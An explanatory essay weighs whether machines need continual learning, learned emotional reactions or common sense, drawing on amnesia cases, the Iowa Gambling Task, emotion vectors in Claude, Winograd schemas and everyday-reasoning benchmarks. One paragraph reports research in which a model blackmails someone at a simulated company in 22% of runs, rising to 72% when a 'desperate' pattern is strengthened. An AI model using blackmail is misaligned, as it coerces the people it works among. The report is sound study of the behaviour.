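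The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71.0 out of 100 and played a toy piano successfully. But none of the models put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed only five dishes in the rack. The main difficulty was grasping, which looks like another skill that is hard to pass on in writing.

Poor control software could also explain some of the failures. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, better controls raised the success rate at standing three bottles upright from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10 with the same model. The test also did not compare models with and without their saved instructions, so it cannot show how much the instructions helped.

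None of these tests lasts as long as a working week. Results from everyday use are less encouraging. Pathways AI found in August that agents with large collections of notes still struggled to learn their users' preferences. The agents may have failed to write good notes, to find them or to apply them, and each failure would need a different remedy.

### Henry Molaison and people with amnesia

Unlike the robots, Henry Molaison could learn physical skills, even though he didn't remember the lessons. In 1953, when Molaison was 27, the surgeon William Scoville treated his severe epilepsy by removing the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. For the rest of his life, Molaison formed almost no new lasting memories of facts or events.

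The operation did not lower his IQ, which Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 as 112, compared with 104 beforehand. He could hold a conversation, and he could keep a number in mind for minutes by concentrating on it. Once distracted, he forgot both the number and that he had been asked to remember it.

Milner also asked him to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror. He improved a great deal over three days, although he did not remember having done the task before.

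Molaison resembles a frozen model in that both can use what they learned earlier and work with new information while it stays in mind or in the context window. His case shows that a person can reason and talk normally without forming new lasting memories of events, so those abilities do not by definition require forming such memories. But he had acquired the abilities over 27 years, while his memory still worked, so his case cannot show that anyone could acquire them without learning.

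He later had a job mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays, but he could not describe the work or the route he took to get there. He could never have made the progress the new employee makes in six months.

In one respect, a frozen model is worse off than Molaison, because his brain kept changing. Besides the star, he slowly learned the layout of a house he moved into after the operation, and could draw its floor plan. A frozen model's weights would record nothing from years of use. But the model can use notes much better than he could, because it can reread hundreds of pages before every task, while Molaison would have forgotten the first page long before he reached the last. His difficulties at work therefore do not show that a model with good notes would have them too.

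People who develop amnesia as children are better evidence about how abilities are acquired. In 1997, the neuroscientist Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues described three young people with damage to the hippocampus that occurred at birth in one case, at age four in another and at age nine in the third. They could not reliably remember the events of the day. Yet all three went to mainstream schools and learned to speak, read and write, and their knowledge of facts was in the low-average to average range.

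These three patients acquired many human abilities without a normal memory for events, so that kind of memory is less necessary than it seems. But they still learned lasting facts and skills, which means their brains kept changing. No known patient has gone on thinking with a brain that had stopped changing, so the evidence from amnesia does not show whether a system with permanently frozen weights could match people over years of work.

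## Whether sound judgement needs learned emotional reactions

A model can read in its notes that a client disputes an invoice. According to the original claim, a machine must also keep acquiring emotional reactions, such as the new employee's habit of checking the address line ever since she sent an invoice to the wrong client. As evidence, Niki cites people whose brain damage left them unable to develop emotions. They could explain what they ought to do but had trouble deciding even what to eat.

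### How an expectation grows

Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972:

ΔV = α(λ − V)

Here V is how strongly an animal expects an outcome when it notices a signal, and ΔV is the change in V after one experience. λ is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it does not, and α sets how fast the animal learns.

Suppose a dog hears a cupboard open just before each injection at the vet's. V starts at 0 and α is 0.3. The first injection raises V by 0.3 × (1 − 0), to 0.3. The second raises it by 0.3 × (1 − 0.3), to 0.51, and the third by 0.3 × (1 − 0.51), to 0.657. The rises get smaller because the injection surprises the dog less each time. If the cupboard then opens three times without an injection, λ is 0 and V falls to 0.46, 0.32 and 0.23.

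One frightening experience can create a lasting fear, which corresponds to an α close to 1. The rule is less accurate about how fears fade. An animal's faded fear often returns after a break, which suggests that the original learning survived. An emotional reaction also changes what the dog attends to and does, so it is more than an expectation.

Reinforcement learning uses a close relative of this rule. A value function estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, so a program can choose between options before it knows how they will turn out. In a simple version, the program updates its estimate after each step:

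change in V(now) = α × (reward + V(next) − V(now))

Suppose an unchecked address leads to a dispute and the client then leaves, which counts as a reward of −1. With α at 0.3 and all values starting at 0, the first such loss lowers the value of a dispute to −0.3. The next time an unchecked address leads to a dispute, the value of not checking falls to −0.09, before anyone knows whether this client will leave. After enough repetitions, the value of not checking is low enough that the program avoids it.

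Such a number can serve some of the functions of an emotional reaction, because it comes from experience, lasts and guides choices. The calculation does not require the program to feel anything.

### Elliot and the somatic marker hypothesis

The best-known patient of the kind Niki describes is a man Damasio called Elliot in his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*. Surgeons had removed a brain tumour from Elliot, along with damaged tissue from his frontal lobes. Afterwards he still did well on tests of intelligence, memory and language, but he could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort some documents. He lost his job, went bankrupt after a bad business venture and divorced twice.

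When Damasio's team gave Elliot social problems to solve, he could list sensible options and foresee their consequences, but he said he still wouldn't know what to do. He also said that topics that had once stirred strong emotions in him no longer did.

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. A somatic marker is a bodily state, or the brain's representation of one, that experience has linked to the expected result of an action. When a person considers a risky investment, for example, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex triggers the unpleasant state that followed similar choices in the past. That state works as an alarm, so she drops the idea without calculating every consequence. A pleasant state works as an incentive. She may experience either state as a gut feeling, or she may not notice it. Without these signals, Elliot had to compare every option by reasoning alone.

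According to *Unconscious knowledge*, Damasio's hypothesis does not require the body to take part each time, because it includes an "as-if body loop" in which the brain reproduces the reaction without the body. So even if Damasio is right about people, a machine might get the same benefit from a stored value. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* rejects the bodily route altogether, calling the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in producing emotions "rather overwhelming".

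### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's group designed a card game to measure the problems of patients like Elliot. A player receives $2,000 in play money and takes cards one at a time from any of four decks. The game ends after 100 cards, but the player does not know this in advance. Every card wins money, and some also carry a loss.

| Deck | Win per card | Losses in the first ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
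|---|---|---|---|
| A (bad) | $100 | five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B (bad) | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C (good) | $50 | five of $50 | +$250 |
| D (good) | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

In a 1997 experiment, ten healthy people and six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex played the game while sensors measured how much their skin sweated. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) report in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that the healthy players, on average, had a hunch about the decks by about the 50th card and could explain which were bad by about the 80th. But they had begun earlier to prefer the good decks and to sweat more in the five seconds before a risky choice.

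The patients did not sweat more before risky choices, and they kept choosing the bad decks. Three of them did so even after working out which decks were bad, while three of the healthy players chose well without ever working it out. Damasio's group concluded that knowledge was not enough for good decisions and that people could sometimes decide well without it.

### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that healthy players knew more than they had reported. The 1997 experiment had asked players only to tell all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland had 20 students play with those questions and another 20 with a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck, estimate its average result and name the deck they would choose if they could use only one from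 then on.

Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice to one from either of the two decks with the best average results for that player so far. The bad decks pay better at first, so a player who prefers them early is responding sensibly to what she has seen.

Each time they were asked, most players could identify one of their two best decks, and they did this more reliably than they chose from those decks. Nearly all the players who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. Of the two clear exceptions, one seemed to be playing at random, and the other gave an adequate reason in words.

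These results remove most of the evidence that emotion guided the players before they knew anything. Maia and McClelland point out that even in the 1997 data, the early preference for good decks was not statistically significant. But they acknowledge that players may have worked out their answers only when asked, so knowledge may not have guided their choices. They also tested no patients and did not measure sweating.

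The bad decks also had the biggest swings between wins and losses, which might explain the sweating instead. When other researchers changed the game so that the good decks had the biggest swings, players sweated more before choosing from those decks and still preferred them. Damasio's group replied that players might have sweated because they expected a good result in one game and a bad result in the other. If so, a player could not tell from sweating alone whether to take the card.

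### Why patients chose decks they knew were bad

Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis concerns emotional signals, whether or not people are conscious of them. They argued that the best evidence for it comes from patients who know what to do but fail to do it, and that Maia and McClelland's experiment does not explain that failure.

Maia and McClelland had suggested that such patients have trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay. Deck B pays out at least eight times before its first loss, so a player has to give up what looks like the best deck. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this by reordering the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at first. With the new order, patients with the same kind of damage played as well overall as healthy people.

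Bechara and colleagues argued that the hypothesis already covers this problem, because a person needs an emotional signal to abandon a choice. They added that the patients left a bad deck after a loss, but returned to it sooner and more often than healthy players. Many of the patients also do very well on a card-sorting test in which the correct rule keeps changing.

The argument about the stop signal makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since any signal that changed a choice could count as emotional. The reordered game is the strongest evidence against Damasio's interpretation. If the patients' main problem had been that they couldn't sense which decks were dangerous, reordering the same cards should not have helped them so much.

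Healthy people also play the game less well than the debate suggests. In *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) counted the cards the 40 students took. Those who answered the original questions took an average of 58.6 good cards out of 100, and those with the detailed questionnaire took 63.55, compared with 50 for random choices. Both groups took many more cards from deck B than from deck A, although both decks lose the same amount in the long run. Chiu and colleagues conclude that players care more about how often they lose than about the final total.

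A very simple program can do better. It keeps one value for each deck, starting at 0, and updates it with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, using the net result of each card as λ and an α of 0.3. It tries every deck once and then always chooses the deck with the highest value. Eight wins raise deck B's value to about 94, and the ninth card lowers it to about −279. If each deck keeps repeating its first ten cards, the program takes only 14 of its 100 cards from the bad decks. It learns to avoid them without a body, and the only information it stores about the game is four numbers.

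Emotional reactions can also make decisions worse. In a 2005 experiment by Baba Shiv, Bechara, Damasio and others, people had 20 chances to bet $1 on a coin toss that paid $2.50 if they won. The average payout was $1.25, so betting every time made sense. People with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet in about 84% of rounds and earned more than healthy people, who bet in about 58% and often declined to bet after a loss.

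Elliot's life is stronger evidence than the card game that sound judgement needs learned emotional reactions, because real decisions rarely come with a running score. He had plenty of knowledge but could not use it to decide. However, his injury may have damaged more than his emotions, including his ability to change course. His brain had also relied on emotion for decades before losing it, whereas a machine could be built to choose in another way from the start.

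### Sutskever on emotions and value functions

In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever described a similar patient when discussing what AI models might lack. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after a stroke or an accident. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that evolution built emotions into people's value functions, and that this may be important for acting effectively in the world.

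He explained the benefit using the training of reasoning models as an example. In the simplest method, a model may take thousands of steps before a program grades its answer, and it learns nothing until then. A value function could indicate much earlier that an approach was failing, just as a chess player who loses a piece by mistake knows that she played badly before the game ends.

Patel was struck that such simple emotions could be so useful, and Sutskever thought their simplicity might be the reason. A complicated guide can work very well in the conditions it was made for, but a simple one keeps working in many others. The emotions people mostly inherited from earlier mammals still serve them well in a modern city, though he said hunger often misleads people who have plenty of food.

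Patel raised two difficulties. First, a model might already have picked up something similar from human text in training. Sutskever accepted that this was possible but not obvious. Second, the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported that it was hard to learn the value of a half-finished solution, because a model can take so many routes and often recovers from a wrong idea. Sutskever answered that this might be difficult but was well within the power of deep learning.

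*On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* relates the point to things people say they would never do. AI systems sometimes do things no similarly intelligent person would, and a strong built-in aversion could prevent some of these mistakes.

Sutskever's argument does not show that emotions are necessary, however. Later in the interview, he said that a model without a value function could do everything that a model with one could do, "just more slowly". Slowness could still matter in practice when experience is scarce. For example, a person cannot go bankrupt repeatedly to learn how to choose a business partner. That would make a good value function necessary, but engineers would not have to copy human emotions to build one.

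### Recognising emotions

Language models are good at working out what people feel. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took every test ten times. On average, the models chose the right answer 81% of the time, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

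One question asks how Alfonso is most likely to feel when an unpleasant supervisor leaves his workplace, and the answer is relief. Others ask what someone should do about an emotion. For example, Surbhi has started a job where nobody is particularly friendly, and the test-taker has to choose from four responses, including making an effort to talk to people and leaving the job.

The models may have seen some of these questions in training, because several of the tests are available online. But ChatGPT-4 also wrote new tests. These were about as difficult as the originals for the 467 people who took both, and other people judged that 88% of the new scenarios had no close match among the old ones.

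High scores on such tests are weak evidence that a model has emotional reactions of its own. Elliot could also say what a person should do in a social situation, but he had trouble when he had to choose for himself. These tests do not measure that kind of choice.

### Internal states that influence choices

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for something closer to an emotional reaction inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt that emotion. They then averaged the model's internal activity over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result for each emotion is a vector, a list of numbers that describes a pattern of activity.

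These patterns responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user said she felt great after taking a painkiller and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose in her message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the pattern for "terrified" became stronger, although the rest of the message was the same and sounded cheerful.

To test whether the patterns affected choices, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then added an emotion's vector to the network's activations while the model read about certain activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen over an alternative half the time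 would now be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

The effects extended to harmful behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes a test in which the model could blackmail someone at a simulated company. It normally did so in 22% of runs. When the researchers strengthened "desperate" and weakened "calm", the rate rose to 72%, and the opposite change reduced it to 0%.

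Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions". The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think the term is too strong. In their view, emotions serve to interpret a situation and to reorganise how the whole system responds to it. Fear, for example, narrows a person's attention, speeds up her decisions and prepares her to escape, and these changes last until the danger has passed. Goldenberg and Gross see some evidence of the first function in Claude but not of the second. The network runs the same fixed sequence of calculations each time it produces a word or part of a word, and an emotion pattern affects the result much as any other information would.

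Marvin Minsky's *From Pain to Suffering* (2005) similarly describes pain as machinery that focuses attention on an injury, pushes other goals aside and teaches a person not to repeat a mistake. A model would need to show comparable effects to meet Goldenberg and Gross's standard. They would accept sustained changes in attention, processing speed and the likelihood of different responses, and do not require a living body.

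This is a reasonable standard, but they have not shown that Claude fails it. A network performs its calculations in a fixed order, but its attention layers weight words differently depending on the context. Researchers could measure whether the "desperate" pattern narrows a model's attention or shortens its deliberation before it acts.

Their other objection is weaker. They argue that a consistent pattern for each emotion is unlike the brain, where the same emotion can produce very different activity on different occasions. But an average over 1,200 stories would look consistent even if the activity varied a lot between stories.

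### Whether anything is felt

None of these experiments shows that a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their results do not imply subjective experience, and Goldenberg and Gross do not require conscious feeling for a state to count as an emotion.

People, too, can recognise a state without minding it. Minsky mentions pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain injury in which people can tell that they are in pain but do not find it unpleasant, and may even laugh. Judgement depends on whether a state changes choices in a useful way, and an unfelt state could do that.

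### Lasting reactions in a frozen model

The original claim requires new emotional reactions, but the patterns in Claude came from its training. They also seem short-lived. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the patterns mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current passage, and found none that continuously tracked a character's mood. The model can recover the mood from earlier text, but only while that text is in its context window.

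A frozen model that starts treating a client warily will need a saved note to do so again the next day. People acquire such reactions differently, because the brain can store a reaction separately from the facts behind it.

In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described a woman with amnesia whose hand he had pricked with a hidden pin. She forgot the incident, but later pulled her hand away when he reached for it. In 1995 Bechara and others reported that brain damage can remove either the memory of such an experience or the learned reaction to it, while leaving the other. They showed people coloured slides, some followed by a loud horn. A patient with damage to the amygdala, a region involved in fear, could say which colours came before the horn, but her skin did not react to them. A patient with damage to the hippocampus had the skin reaction but could not say which colours came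 before the horn.

A frozen model with notes is more like the patient with amygdala damage, since it has the fact and has to work out what to do about it. That may be enough in the case of the wrong address, because a note that the model reads before every task, with an instruction to check every address, would produce the same behaviour as the employee's unease.

Software could also store the reaction itself. For each client, a program might keep a value that rises by the Rescorla–Wagner rule after every dispute, and warn the model when the value passes 0.5. The second dispute would trigger the warning, and the value would still be there a year later. The system would then have a learned, lasting tendency that steers attention and choice, even though the model's weights never changed.

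But someone has to decide what the program should track and which outcomes count as bad. The employee needs no such list, and after one embarrassing mistake she may also become more careful with attachments, phone numbers and clients who have similar names. Some of the methods for updating weights might generalize a lesson this way, though they could also generalize it too far. A fair test would let a model make a serious mistake in one session and then, weeks later, give it a different task that carries the same kind of risk but isn't mentioned in its notes.

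## Whether resolving ambiguous language needs common sense that machines lack

The last part of the original claim is that a machine needs common sense to work out what ambiguous language means. This dispute began in machine translation, where some researchers in the 1950s hoped to build programs that could translate as well as a qualified person, without a human editor. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) used a six-word sentence as his main evidence that such programs were out of reach.

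Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable" program could interpret "pen" as an English reader does in the sentence "The box was in the pen," which describes where a boy called John finally finds his toy box. A pen can be something to write with or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator usually has to choose a different word for each. An English reader chooses the enclosure at once because she knows roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are.

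Bar-Hillel was arguing against a suggestion that the mathematician Warren Weaver had circulated in 1949, that a program could settle a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to a text. Nothing in the story about John gives the size of a toy box. Nearby words can also mislead. A program that took "inkstand" as a sign that "pen" meant the writing tool would correctly read "The pen was in the inkstand" but misread "The inkstand was in the pen."

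Bar-Hillel's colleagues asked why nobody could give the machine this knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he thought absurd because people know an unlimited number of facts. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine and so on, and she works these facts out when she needs them. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might make such inferences too, but he knew of no serious proposal for making it do so in the situations where a person would.

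This is a good argument that translation requires knowledge of the world, but a much weaker one that no imaginable program could have that knowledge, since it relies on the lack of proposals in 1960. Margaret Masterman, who led a language research group in Cambridge, had already replied to an earlier version of the argument. Masterman (1959) looked for what Bar-Hillel's example sentences had in common, and defended the more modest goal of "reasonably idiomatic" automatic translation.

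Bar-Hillel also warned against judging progress by the share of ambiguities a program had removed. If a program settles on one translation for 16 words of a 20-word sentence but leaves three possible translations for each of the other four, the sentence still has 3⁴, or 81, possible versions. He expected those last few words to take many times more work than all the others.

### The councilmen, the trophy and the suitcase

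The best-known test of this kind of ambiguity comes from Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis, which includes the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. As with the ladder and the van, readers seem to rely on background knowledge, here about councils, protests and reasons for refusing a permit.

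In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using such pairs, which he called Winograd schemas, to test whether programs understood language. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, list three rules that a pair must meet besides having this form:

1. The nouns alone do not give the answer away. This excludes "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills cannot be pregnant.
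2. Common word pairings do not give it away either. This excludes a sentence about a racing car that passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often appear together.
3. Both sentences sound natural, ideally so natural that a reader does not notice the ambiguity.

Levesque's first example was "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." "It" refers to the trophy, but if the last word is "small", "it" refers to the suitcase.

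In the test, a program is given one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and must identify which noun the pronoun refers to. This prevents many shortcuts from working. For example, a program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun will choose the suitcase in both versions and be right in only one. A program that relies on any other clue that doesn't depend on the changed word will also score 50% on average.

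Good schemas were harder to write than the designers expected. Ernest Davis wrote most of the original collection in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour. The standard set has 273 sentences.

Some researchers doubted from the start that the test would measure what Levesque wanted. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding.

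### How a language model chooses

A program can use a language model's next-word probabilities to solve a schema. It writes two versions of the sentence, each with one of the candidates in place of the pronoun, and compares how probable they are. The probability of a whole sentence is:

P(sentence) = P(first word) × P(second word, given the first) × P(third word, given the first two) × …

Both versions of the trophy sentence are the same up to "because", so only the rest matters. The numbers in this table are made up:

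| Version | Probability of the candidate | Probability of the words after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| …because the trophy is too large | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.003 |
| …because the suitcase is too large | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| …because the trophy is too small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| …because the suitcase is too small | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.036 |

If the program compares the products, it chooses the suitcase both times and gets the first sentence wrong. The model gives "the suitcase" a much higher probability than "the trophy" after "because", whatever comes next. The program can remove this bias by ignoring the candidate's probability and comparing only the probabilities of the words after it. It then chooses the trophy for "large", since 0.15 is more than 0.02, and the suitcase for "small", since 0.18 is more than 0.01. According to *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025), Trinh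 and Le found in 2018 that this partial comparison works better than comparing whole sentences.

This calculation never looks up the size of anything. It gives the right answers only if training has adjusted the weights so that "too large" is more likely after the thing that goes inside and "too small" is more likely after the container. People disagree about whether such a model knows something about containers or has only learned how people write about them.

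### From guesswork to 90%

Most early programs combined hand-written rules with facts from databases or web searches. The only public contest, held at an AI conference in 2016, used 60 pronouns from existing texts such as novels. Six systems entered, and the best scored 58%.

One difficulty was turning ordinary sentences into a form that a program could reason about. Kocijan and colleagues report that a program Sharma published in 2019 solved 84.2% of the schemas when people analysed the sentences and supplied the background knowledge by hand. When software analysed the sentences, it solved fewer than half.

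Language models improved much faster. In 2018 a rule-based system that searched the web scored 57.1% on the 273 sentences, and Trinh and Le's language model scored 63.7%. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 70.7% in 2019. That May, Vid Kocijan reached 72.5% by training a model further on pronoun problems, and by November a group led by Keisuke Sakaguchi had reached 90.1%. People scored 92.1% in a 2015 study that used 143 of the schemas.

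Sakaguchi's group had also created a larger and supposedly harder test called WinoGrande. They paid online workers to write about 44,000 sentences, giving each worker a random topic so that the sentences would vary. Other workers checked that people could answer them easily. The researchers then removed sentences that a program could answer from superficial patterns:

1. A language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers.
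2. Many simple classifiers, each trained on a random part of the data, tried to find the answer from those numbers.
3. The researchers discarded sentences that more than 75% of the classifiers answered correctly.
4. They repeated the process until 12,282 sentences remained.

People scored 94% on WinoGrande, while the best model at its release scored 79.1%. By 2021 a model had reached 91.3%.

### Why the test's designers were not convinced

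*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* accepts that models now solve the schemas but denies that this shows common sense. Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped Levesque design the challenge, co-wrote the paper with Marcus and others.

Their first objection is that some items break the rules. Other researchers found that common word associations reveal the answers to 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs but seldom about repairing trees.

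WinoGrande has worse problems. One question is whether the tables or the tablecloths were square, though the sentence already mentions "round tables" and "square tablecloths". The filter often removed only one sentence of a pair, and by Kocijan and colleagues' count 56% of the remaining sentences have no twin. A program can gain from a shortcut on these sentences because the twins that might have offset the gain are missing.

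The second objection is that the answers may have been in the models' training data. Researchers have been discussing these schemas online since 2011. According to Gevers and colleagues, RedPajama, a large public collection of training text, contains 58.2% of them. A model that had memorised those and guessed the rest would score about 79%.

Third, a model trained on pronoun problems may be unable to use that knowledge for anything else. In 2022, models that chose the right noun often could not pick the correct explanation for their choice. The schemas also cover only part of how people use pronouns. For example, in "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", "they" refers to people the sentence never mentions.

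Kocijan and colleagues say that it was a mistake to assume a computer must do a task the way people do it, and that common-sense knowledge turned out not to be necessary for resolving pronouns.

If that is right, the schemas cannot support the claim that resolving ambiguity needs common sense that machines lack, because the models either have the relevant knowledge or resolve the pronouns without it. A defender of the claim has to point to other kinds of ambiguity that machines still handle badly.

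### The case that models learned the knowledge from text

Tegmark took the opposing view, that models acquired everyday knowledge by learning to predict text. People often write about things that do not fit, such as sofas in doorways and feet in shoes, and they nearly always write that the thing going in is too large or that the space is too small. A network will predict such sentences about thousands of different objects better if it can tell which object is supposed to go inside which.

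Word associations explain little of the models' success, since a model that got all 37 of the easy sentences right and guessed the other 236 would score about 57%. Special training on pronouns cannot explain all of it either, because GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the 273 sentences in 2020 without such training. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that one of the main critical studies tested only models that had been trained this way.

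Memorisation is harder to rule out for the original schemas, but it explains less of the success on WinoGrande. Of the 1,267 WinoGrande sentences they used, Gevers and colleagues found only 22 in RedPajama and none in the Pile, both large text collections. Models trained on RedPajama did not do significantly better on those 22 sentences, though so few sentences might not reveal a moderate effect.

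A pattern that works for any object and container would serve much the same purpose as knowledge, so calling what the models learned "linguistic patterns" does not settle the dispute. Kocijan and colleagues suggest a useful way to tell the difference. The facts about the trophy also apply to milk in a bottle, a picture on a page and data in a computer's memory, and a person can use them to pack a box as well as to read a sentence. If a model has this knowledge, it should still perform well when the wording changes, and on other tasks that depend on the same facts.

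### Changing the wording

Gevers and colleagues tested the effect of wording by rewriting the WinoGrande sentences so that the missing word came last. The trophy sentence, for instance, might become "Because of its excessive size, what doesn't fit in the suitcase is the ___." Five language models produced candidate rewrites. The researchers chose the best, corrected many of them by hand, and removed 82 flawed sentences.

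Every model tested did worse on the new versions. The largest Llama 2 model fell from 78% to 70%, and the largest Gemma 2 model from 66% to 56%. Guessing would give 50%. Scores fell much further on a sample of 100 of the original Winograd sentences, from 88% to 66% for the largest Llama 2 model and from 92% to 62% for one Llama 1 model.

One would expect the bigger fall on the older test if models had memorised part of it. But models also did worse on rewritten WinoGrande sentences that they had probably never seen, so memorisation probably isn't the whole explanation.

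The scoring may be part of the reason. Nothing follows the candidate in the rewritten sentences, so the program has to compare the probabilities of the candidates themselves. A model may assign one noun a higher probability than the other for reasons unrelated to the meaning, a problem the partial comparison had avoided. Gevers and colleagues think their method is fairer because the whole context comes before the candidate. Their experiment changed the wording and the scoring together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

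The models tested were also old by 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the models of 2026. They are still good evidence that scores on Winograd schemas exaggerated what the tested models could do.

### The walk to the car wash

In early 2026 a simpler question became popular. A user of the social network Mastodon told four AI systems that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four told him to walk. He had to drive, because the car had to be at the car wash to be washed.

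The difficulty is in working out what the user wants, since no word in the question is as ambiguous as "pen". If the question is only about how to travel 50 metres, the answer is "walk", but a listener who uses common sense takes it as a question about how to get the car washed.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports a larger test by Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. Each of the 53 models had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first attempt, 42 chose "walk". When Opper asked each model ten more times, only five chose "drive" every time, while 33 never did. Some models came close. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car would still be at home.

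Correct answers sometimes came from faulty reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar first answered "drive", on the grounds that growing the food to fuel a walk causes more pollution than driving 50 metres. It answered "walk" on the next ten attempts, with much the same argument.

Opper also asked 10,000 people the same question, and only 71.5% chose "drive". They were choosing between two buttons and had no particular reason to think hard, so some probably answered carelessly. But the result still counts against the idea that everyone finds the answer obvious. Seven of the 53 models did better than these people, and GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, did about as well.

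Newer models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time, an improvement on Claude Opus 4.5, which was always wrong. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were also always wrong, even though they came after GPT-5. In a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 models still chose walking.

### Broader tests of everyday reasoning

A single question cannot show how widely a model fails. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions covering 20 kinds of mistake. One asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should search online for a solution or call the provider. GPT-4o answered 39.7% of the questions correctly, GPT-5.4 answered 70.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before answering, answered 80.3%.

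Some kinds of mistake have almost disappeared. The eight models averaged 95% on questions about rapid growth. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking got every question right in five categories, including those with a hidden false premise or an impossible order of events. But it scored only 40% in each of two other categories, questions about what someone could see from a particular place and questions that depended on exactly what a phrase covered. Each category has only five questions, so these figures are rough.

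Thinking for longer raised the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by only about three percentage points each, and lowered their scores in some categories. Tang suggests that further reasoning can sometimes lead a model from a correct first answer to a wrong one.

SimpleBench, another test, has a human score for comparison. Epoch AI describes it as 213 six-option multiple-choice questions covering space, time, social situations and trick wording. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% on an earlier edition, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview later scored 76.4%. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* now lists Claude Fable as the top model, with 81.9%. Nine people averaged 83.7% on a selection of the questions. With so few people tested, the 1.8-point difference is too small to show that people do better than the model.

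| Test | People | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 92.1% | 57.1% (2018) | 90.1% (2019) |
| WinoGrande | 94% | 79.1% (2019) | 91.3% (2021) |
| SimpleBench | 83.7% | 41.7% (o1-preview) | 81.9% (Claude Fable) |
| Car wash question | 71.5% | 0% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 100% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| BrainBench | not measured | 39.7% (GPT-4o) | 80.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

On each test with a human score, at least one model has exceeded that score or come within three percentage points of it. The best models still fail on questions that people wrote to trick them, but less often than models did two years earlier.

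### Knowledge that models fail to use

SaliTrap is the hardest of the recent tests. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 1,145 requests for help with plans that cannot work, and surrounded the flaw in each with numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. A user might want to carry water with a slotted spoon, light a lighter 50 metres under water or pay with a photograph of banknotes. To pass, a model must point out the problem and not provide a plan that ignores it.

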